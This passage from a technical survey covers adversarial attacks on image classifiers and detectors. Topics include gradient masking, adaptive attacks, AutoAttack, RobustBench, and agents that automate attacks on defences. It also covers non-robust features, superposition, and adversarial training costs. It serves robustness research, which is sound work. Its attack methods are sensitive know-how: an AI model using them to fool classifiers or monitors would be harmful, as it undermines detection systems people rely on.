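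In the same re-test, adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network with encoding against their own weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Defense-GAN, which redraws an image with a generative network before classifying it, was the only defence that was just partly broken. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

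### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five results that suggest masked gradients. Each would be impossible or very unlikely if the white-box attack were working properly.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attack can correct its course on the way, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows more, so the gradients must be misleading.
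- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the dog with an ostrich, so the failure must lie in the attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a directed search should do better.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that fits a small budget also fits a large one, so a good attack can only gain from the extra room.

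*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more steps should increase an attack's success. The evaluation of thermometer encoding showed one sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples from a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were often so confident that their two probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. Rounding errors then made the gradients zero. On another network, the success of a many-step attack did not rise steadily with the budget.

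Signs of masking are a good reason to distrust a reported accuracy, but their absence is only a weak reason to trust it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked networks do not show them. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole evaluation checklist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests treating masking as a matter of degree and looking for a way to measure it.

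Estimating robustness without running an attack does not always help either. CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a change is needed to fool a model, has the same weakness. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a staircase function, much like the rounding step in the toy example, can make this estimate too high.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

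Designers responded by testing their own defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are built against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences evaluated this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks.

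Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences for their variety of strategies rather than at random, so the results cannot show what share of all published defences would fail. But they reported results for every defence they selected. When they sent their findings to the designers, every team but one accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over a baseline model.

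The re-tests needed no new techniques, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had maximised a loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed the adversarial examples. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough. Several defences tried to detect altered images. An effective attack on these was to alter an image so that its representation in one of the network's inner layers matched that of a natural image from another class.

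k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), one of the thirteen, deliberately masks gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 and k is 1, the layer passes on 5.0, 0 and 0. If the second output rises to 5.1, the layer passes on 0, 5.1 and 0. Over many layers, a tiny change to the image can replace many of the selected outputs and make the prediction jump. The gradient is correct up to the next jump, but the attacker cannot use it to predict what lies beyond. The designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

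### A fixed test that needs no tuning

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to get as far as possible with automation. Their test, AutoAttack, has four components and uses the same settings for every deterministic model:

- *Auto-PGD* with the usual cross-entropy loss chooses its own step size. It starts at 2ε, and at set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
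- Auto-PGD with a second loss, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- *FAB*, another white-box attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- *Square Attack* is a black-box attack that searches at random, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

The second loss is there to deal with overconfident networks. Let z be the network's raw scores, or *logits*, with z_y the score of the true label and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores. In its simplest form, the loss is

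DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃).

If the true label scores 5 and the next two labels score 3 and 1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, but it lowers the runner-up's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero too, while the DLR is still −0.5. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% using cross-entropy and to 41.16% using DLR.

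Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for thirteen models and more than 30 points for eight. For a typical model it was about four points, so many of the original figures were somewhat too high but not worthless. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

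One of the MNIST models came with a certificate proving that its accuracy under attack was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the attack missed failures on at most 0.64% of the images. AutoAttack's results on most of the other models cannot be checked this way.

k-WTA, which was also among the 49, shows why the test needs several kinds of attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, later added the last row by running Square Attack from 30 random starts.

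| Attack on the k-WTA network | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| The designers' own evaluation | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 runs | 7.40% |

FAB fooled the network on no additional images, and the most successful attack used no gradients. White-box access was useful here mainly for understanding why the gradients were unreliable. Across all 49 models, however, Auto-PGD with DLR measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported on 45, and Square Attack did so on 17, though Square Attack was usually the strongest on MNIST.

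### RobustBench and the risk of tuning to the test

RobustBench is a public ranking built around AutoAttack. Designers submit a trained network, and the maintainers test it themselves at a fixed budget, such as 8 of 255 brightness steps for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. They accept only networks that have non-zero input gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules keep out the main kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues found, but they may also exclude some good defences. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but they knew of no standard test that would measure such defences reliably.

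When a test is fixed and public, designers may build networks that withstand it but not other attacks. RobustBench has two safeguards against this. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved, which is one sign of masking. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, only k-WTA had triggered the warning. Outsiders can also submit results from their own adaptive attacks, and the ranking then shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

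The second safeguard works only if outsiders submit evaluations. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on them and received too few to keep up with the field. A high rank on RobustBench is therefore more trustworthy for a network that many people have tried to break than for a new one tested only with AutoAttack. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that fixed tests also often overstate how well defences protect language-model agents.

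RobustBench is still widely used. In 2021, its best CIFAR-10 entry kept 66.56% accuracy under L∞ attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a WideResNet-94-16, a very large image network, as the top entry on the same ranking. The paper omits the FAB attack from its own tests because it was much less effective than the others. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the ranked models with ordinary networks and finds that the newest ones lose less accuracy on unaltered images than early ones did, though the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

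### Whether the tester's skill decides the result

AutoAttack reduced k-WTA's robust accuracy to 18.50%, and getting it down to 7.40% required someone to notice an odd result. Critics can fairly say that robust accuracy depends on the tester's skill as well as the model. This casts doubt only on claims that a defence works, because anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered images through the model.

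If AI agents could do the expert's work, more defences would be tested properly. AutoAdvExBench measures how close they are to doing so. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget, 1,000 images and, optionally, the paper describing the defence. It has to return altered images that fool the model. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it brings the model's accuracy below half its original level.

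They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, and most of the code they tried would not run even after a few hours of work. They got 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, rewritten from published defences to be as short and clear as possible.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
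|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. All the scores date from 2025, so they probably understate what agents can do now. The gap between the columns matters more than the exact values. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences, a difference that a test made only of exercises would not have shown.

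In the first version, the agents worked through four stages, which shows where they failed. Sonnet 3.7 ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, in getting awkward code to run and making it differentiable. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a sum of the pixels, which, unlike a BPDA stand-in, had no connection to the original step. Agents that met masked gradients at the last stage never found the right repair.

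Even giving the agent a published attack on the same defence did not noticeably improve its success. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they simplified some defences so that they could include so many, so breaking the benchmark version does not prove that the original defence is broken. Still, the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated looks weaker than it did in 2020. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

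### What a broken defence teaches its designers

A re-test that breaks a defence does not provide a better one. A designer whose network's accuracy drops from 52% to 7% under a stronger attack has learned that an idea failed, and perhaps why, but may have no replacement. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they defeated may have merit in another form.

Re-tests help researchers decide what to build on. Croce and Hein found that several defences advertised as better than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues were significantly less robust. Without a re-test, other researchers might have spent years extending them. The best entries in the ranking that Croce and colleagues analysed were still variants of adversarial training, improved with extra data and changes to the training procedure.

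Sometimes a re-test also points to a specific repair. Many of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues examined had claimed, like the inventors of thermometer encoding, that adding their method would strengthen adversarial training. Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples. The designer of such a defence can retrain the network on examples from the attack that broke it.

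## Controlled experiments: what attacks reveal about training data and architecture

A re-test can prove that a model is weak without explaining why. Researchers look for a cause by changing one thing, such as the training images or the width of a layer, holding the rest fixed and attacking the model again. They also use gradients to build training images that contain some patterns and lack others, which nobody could do by hand.

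### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are fragile because of what they learn from their data. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is *robust* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

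E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the feature x₁ is robust because a small change cannot flip it, and the many weak features are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so the network will use the weak features too.

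Tsipras and colleagues deliberately put those features into their data. To find out whether photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

The *robust dataset* keeps only the features that an adversarially trained (robust) network uses. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues picked another image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to bring the output of the robust network's last hidden layer, g, close to its output for x. They gave the resulting image x_r, which minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, the label of x. The features that the robust network uses still predict the label, while all other features come from the random starting image and should not predict it.

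They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. It was accurate and fairly robust on normal test photographs, though it fell short of the network that had supplied the features. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source. Training on those images gave good accuracy but almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure alone cannot explain the result. New networks with a different architecture from the source behaved the same way, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encoded the source network's parameters.

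Ilyas and colleagues built the *mislabelled dataset* from adversarial examples made by attacking an ordinary network. If the rule was to turn cats into deer, for example, they altered a picture of a cat until the network classified it as a deer, then labelled it "deer". The changes were so small that a person sees ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, they had an L2 length of at most 0.5, equivalent to moving every colour value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

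A new network trained on these images can learn to associate "deer" with either cat shapes or the faint pattern that the attack added. Testing the network on ordinary photographs distinguishes the two. A network that relies on cat shapes will call a cat a deer. One that relies on faint patterns will do well only if natural photographs of deer and cats contain such patterns too. If the attack had exploited only quirks of the original network, nothing in the dataset would help the new network classify real photographs.

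Ilyas and colleagues also made a version with random target labels, so an image's visible content is unrelated to its label. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

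Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the images' visible content points to the wrong answer throughout training. The faint patterns must therefore be real regularities in photographs, and a gradient attack on one network was enough to extract them.

### Replies: bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published several replies and a response from the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

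Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random labels. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to move it by 0.1. Because the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. But the attack raises it slightly in every image it pushes toward "cat" and lowers it slightly in every image it pushes toward "dog", so a network could learn the right rule from a small shift in a feature people can see. Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to robust features.

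The fixed rule avoids this problem. A cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9 after the attack, so the feature still points to the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues had designed the rule partly for this reason, and the 43.7% result is better evidence for their claim than the 63.3% result.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was only distilling the old one, or copying what it had learned, since networks can also learn from wrongly labelled images that nobody has attacked. A mediocre network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. Another network trained on that label would learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because copied features can help on new photographs only if they were already useful.

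In another reply, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, the fine detail that people find meaningless, and the networks still learned to classify them. So gradient attacks are one of several ways to discover that a network uses patterns people ignore.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, posed a more serious challenge by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern at all. He trained a target network f and ten more networks fᵢ of the same design from different random starting points. Ordinary PGD changes the image to make f answer with the target label. Nakkiran's version adds a second aim, which is to keep the other ten networks answering correctly:

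xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · [ ∇ₓL(f, xₜ, target) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xₜ, true label) ] ).

A pattern that really belongs to the target class would sway all eleven networks, so the second term removes it. What remains should be peculiar to f. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, shifting every label one place along the list of classes. These are his results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps:

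| Measurement | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attack success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the altered images: true label given | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network trained on the altered images: shifted label given | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two attacks fool the target about equally often, but a new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing that helped it predict the true labels. Instead, it learned to label cat shapes as deer. Attack success alone therefore cannot show whether an attacker has found a pattern in the data or a quirk of one network. An experimenter can find out by training a new network on the altered images or by checking whether the attack transfers to another network.

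Even with plain PGD, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so it relied more on patterns people can see. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it gave the true label more often, 33.2% of the time against 27.3% for the shifted label. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on their own fixed-rule dataset also favoured the non-robust patterns. How much a network learns from these patterns evidently depends on the norm and the budget.

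Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to +1, and a simple classifier could withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, wrong labels included. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

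Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They claim that removing bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. Nakkiran's experiments do not refute their claim, and rule out only the stronger reading suggested by the paper's title.

### Too many features for the space

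Non-robust features explain which patterns a network learns, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested that the way it stores them also creates a weakness. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. The overlaps rarely matter because most features are absent from most inputs.

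Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

This sum is called *interference*. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. If an ordinary image contains two of these at strength 1, the interference is at most 0.1, and the network can learn to ignore it. But as with the toy classifier, an attacker can coordinate many small changes so that they add up. Changing all 100 features by only 0.1, each in the harmful direction, shifts the reading of feature j by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

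Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them such a network represents. Across 30 networks trained on increasingly rare features, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the original attack of Elhage and colleagues. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

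The correlation of 0.99 is not decisive, because making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the attack runs. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that it should bias the result against their claim. The amount of superposition also doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the network stored its features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

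Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, on versions of ResNet18 with different degrees of adversarial training. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

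In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the width of a layer. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This rule gives the true label of any altered input, so they could distinguish a real adversarial example from a change that made another class correct. A linear network had to pass the evidence for k classes through m hidden units. When m equalled k, the network represented the classes as directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. When m was smaller, attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the part of the input that held evidence for that class.

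They also derived the best attack from class j to class k, which is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_e holds the weights into the hidden layer and w_k and w_j are the weights that read out the two classes. The changes found by PGD matched this direction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the expression is the gradient, which PGD would follow with or without overlap. The support for a causal claim comes from the experiment with m equal to k.

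Stevinson and colleagues then tested *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They placed a narrow layer before the final classification step and measured whether an attack from "truck" to "car" also changed the scores of other classes as their overlaps predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Geometry partly explains the difference, because in two dimensions a shift towards "car" and away from "truck" can take few directions.

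More importantly, the correlation describes the shape of successful attacks, not how easily they succeed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the adversarial robustness of these transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. Giving the ten classes enough room removed most of the overlap at the last step but did not make the networks robust. Something else must have kept them fragile, perhaps superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

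Adversarial training offers another test, because if superposition is the cause, training that makes a network robust should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the reverse. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring the reconstruction error. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

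F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If four features are equally active, F = 4, which in a layer of two neurons means two features per neuron. Adversarial training could raise F while improving robustness when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but F fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. This pattern held for several architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures.

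This contradicts the simple version of the theory, in which more superposition always means more vulnerability. A version in which the arrangement of features also matters could still be true, because F counts features without measuring how their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis had already conjectured that some arrangements are safer than others. But this version allows robustness to come with either more or fewer features, so it predicts little until somebody can measure the arrangement in a real network.

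In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two explanations. He argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of sparsity he tried. But the set-up made this outcome very likely. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length. At his sparsest setting, the budget was nearly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. A network loses little by ignoring features that an attacker can easily overwrite. In photographs, by contrast, Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust patterns that were useful for accuracy.

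### Comparing architectures

Researchers can also use attacks to compare designs, but a difference between two trained networks is hard to interpret. Suppose a vision transformer keeps more accuracy under PGD than a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The two may also differ in size, optimiser, amount of training data and the random crops and distortions used in training, and any of these could explain the gap. To attribute the gap to architecture, an experimenter has to match these factors, or at least show that the gap remains when each network is trained the way the other was.

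Comparisons between versions of one design need the same care. When Stevinson and colleagues narrowed their transformer's layer from ten units to two, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.3% to 58.7%. This drop could itself have increased the overlap between classes, so they repeated the measurement on ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose accuracy changed less. The overlap grew in the same way, which makes it unlikely that the loss of accuracy caused it.

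Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks with all the standard architectural components became robust when trained on the robust dataset, so none of those components makes fragility inevitable. They leave open the possibility that only certain architectures can learn some of the fragile patterns.

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) found that object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them, can fail differently under attack depending on their architecture. Standard untargeted attacks make the boxes disappear on conventional detectors, whether convolutional or transformer-based. Kang and Baek also tested four detectors built from *spiking neural networks*. A spiking unit accumulates input over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. The simplest versions send only ones and zeros, which saves energy on specialised chips.

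Three of the four lost their boxes, as conventional detectors do. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes under a 10-step PGD attack at 8 brightness steps, but nearly all of them were wrong. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. In one picture, it correctly found five objects before the attack and reported five nonexistent ones afterwards, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the number of detections drops would have missed the attack.

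Kang and Baek measure this with an index, the percentage of mAP lost minus the percentage of boxes lost. The index is near zero when both fall by similar percentages and large when the boxes remain but are wrong.

| Detector and attack | Boxes lost | mAP lost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny (conventional), PGD, 8 steps of brightness | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 2 steps of brightness | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
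| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 4 steps of brightness | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO, PGD, 8 steps of brightness | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| EMS-YOLO, Auto-PGD, 8 steps of brightness | 89.0% | 89.4% | +0.4 |

At the smallest budget, EMS-YOLO loses its boxes like any other detector. The more important result is in the last row, where Auto-PGD, the stronger attack from AutoAttack, made nearly all the boxes disappear and left hardly any trace of the unusual failure. The attack is meant to minimise the detector's total confidence, so one that leaves many confident boxes has not fully succeeded. Kang and Baek maintain that masked gradients are not responsible, partly because attacks computed on other detectors had no effect on EMS-YOLO. They had not yet run the full AutoAttack suite, which includes a gradient-free search.

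The failure is real whatever its cause, because a weak attack produced it and a weak attacker could produce it again. Kang and Baek's explanation is less certain. EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four detectors that meets all their requirements for low-power chips: binary signals, additions without multiplications, and no dense matrix products. They suspect that this combination caused the failure. YOLOv3-tiny is a good control because it shares EMS-YOLO's training pipeline and dataset, but the two differ in their main networks as well as their arithmetic. With only one detector in the category, nobody can separate the category's effect from that detector's peculiarities, and Kang and Baek leave the cause open.

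### From a cause to a repair

If an experiment has correctly identified the cause of a vulnerability, removing that cause should make the model more robust. It did in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, where the network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues add that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting. An engineer with a similar problem would know to clean the labels or stop training earlier.

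The robust dataset also passes, because changing only the images changed the robustness of the network trained on them. Ilyas and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 versions. The dataset is limited as a repair because building its images requires a network that has already been adversarially trained.

Research on superposition has produced no comparable repair for real networks, but Stevinson and colleagues found that *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large parameters, is worth checking. When they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and attacks followed the overlaps between classes much more closely. They warn that such penalties may create vulnerabilities by accident. A designer would still need to measure how much, if at all, lighter weight decay raises robust accuracy.

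The usual repairs failed for EMS-YOLO. Twenty epochs of adversarial training at one learning rate reduced its mAP on clean images from 0.59 to 0.16, while its mAP under attack rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. Filtering the images before detection recovered at most 0.249. Under attack, the false boxes tended to be smaller and have lower confidence scores than genuine ones, and a monitor could check for both without the correct labels. But the severity of the failure varied so much from image to image that Kang and Baek doubt any fixed threshold would work.

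## Training experiments: does attacking a model make it more robust?

Twenty epochs of adversarial training did little to make EMS-YOLO more robust, but the method has worked much better on image classifiers. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. After adversarial training, the same architecture had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 89.3% under a PGD attack of 100 steps with 20 restarts. The dataset and perturbation budget were also the same, so the difference came from the training.

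### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst allowed version of each example:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is a white-box attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. Each round has four steps:

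1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current parameters. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 255-step brightness scale.
3. Calculate how the loss on the altered images responds to each parameter, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to run afresh each time because the update changes the network, and old adversarial examples may no longer fool it.

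Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut. At the inner maximum, no small change in δ can increase the loss. If the parameters change slightly, the attacker's adjustment therefore has a negligible effect on the loss, and the gradient with δ held fixed is correct. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a neural network's loss can have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore had to rely on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

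In a linear classifier, as in the toy classifier, the worst L∞ attack lowers the margin (the score in favour of the true label) by ε for each unit of weight. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the average margin, but the attack subtracts 0.06. A unit on x₁ adds 0.9, and the attack subtracts the same 0.06. Training against this attacker therefore removes the weak features and keeps x₁.

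Adversarial training also requires more network capacity than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though it could learn to classify images when trained on unaltered ones. Wider networks did better under attack.

### The best results so far

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The leading entries on RobustBench do much better, even against the stronger AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* lists them as follows:

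| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable. All four entries use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's features after training, so adversarial training may not account for all of their robustness.

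The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a vision transformer with 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). The transformer is slightly less robust than the leader but more accurate on unaltered images, at 95.76%.

### What the training costs

Running the attack inside the training loop takes a lot of computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that an attack of N steps makes training about N times slower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

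A rough count gives a similar figure. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards, passes the gradient back through the layers and computes the gradient for each parameter. Each of these takes about the same amount of compute. An attack step needs only the first two, so ten attack steps take as much compute as about 6.7 ordinary steps. Bartoldson and colleagues use TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss balances accuracy on the original image against consistency under attack. Its update processes both the original and the attacked image, which brings the total to nearly nine ordinary steps.

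Wong and colleagues tried to cut the cost by replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. They also used general tricks for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The last three rows of their CIFAR-10 results use these tricks:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
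|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, as Mądry and colleagues reported | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
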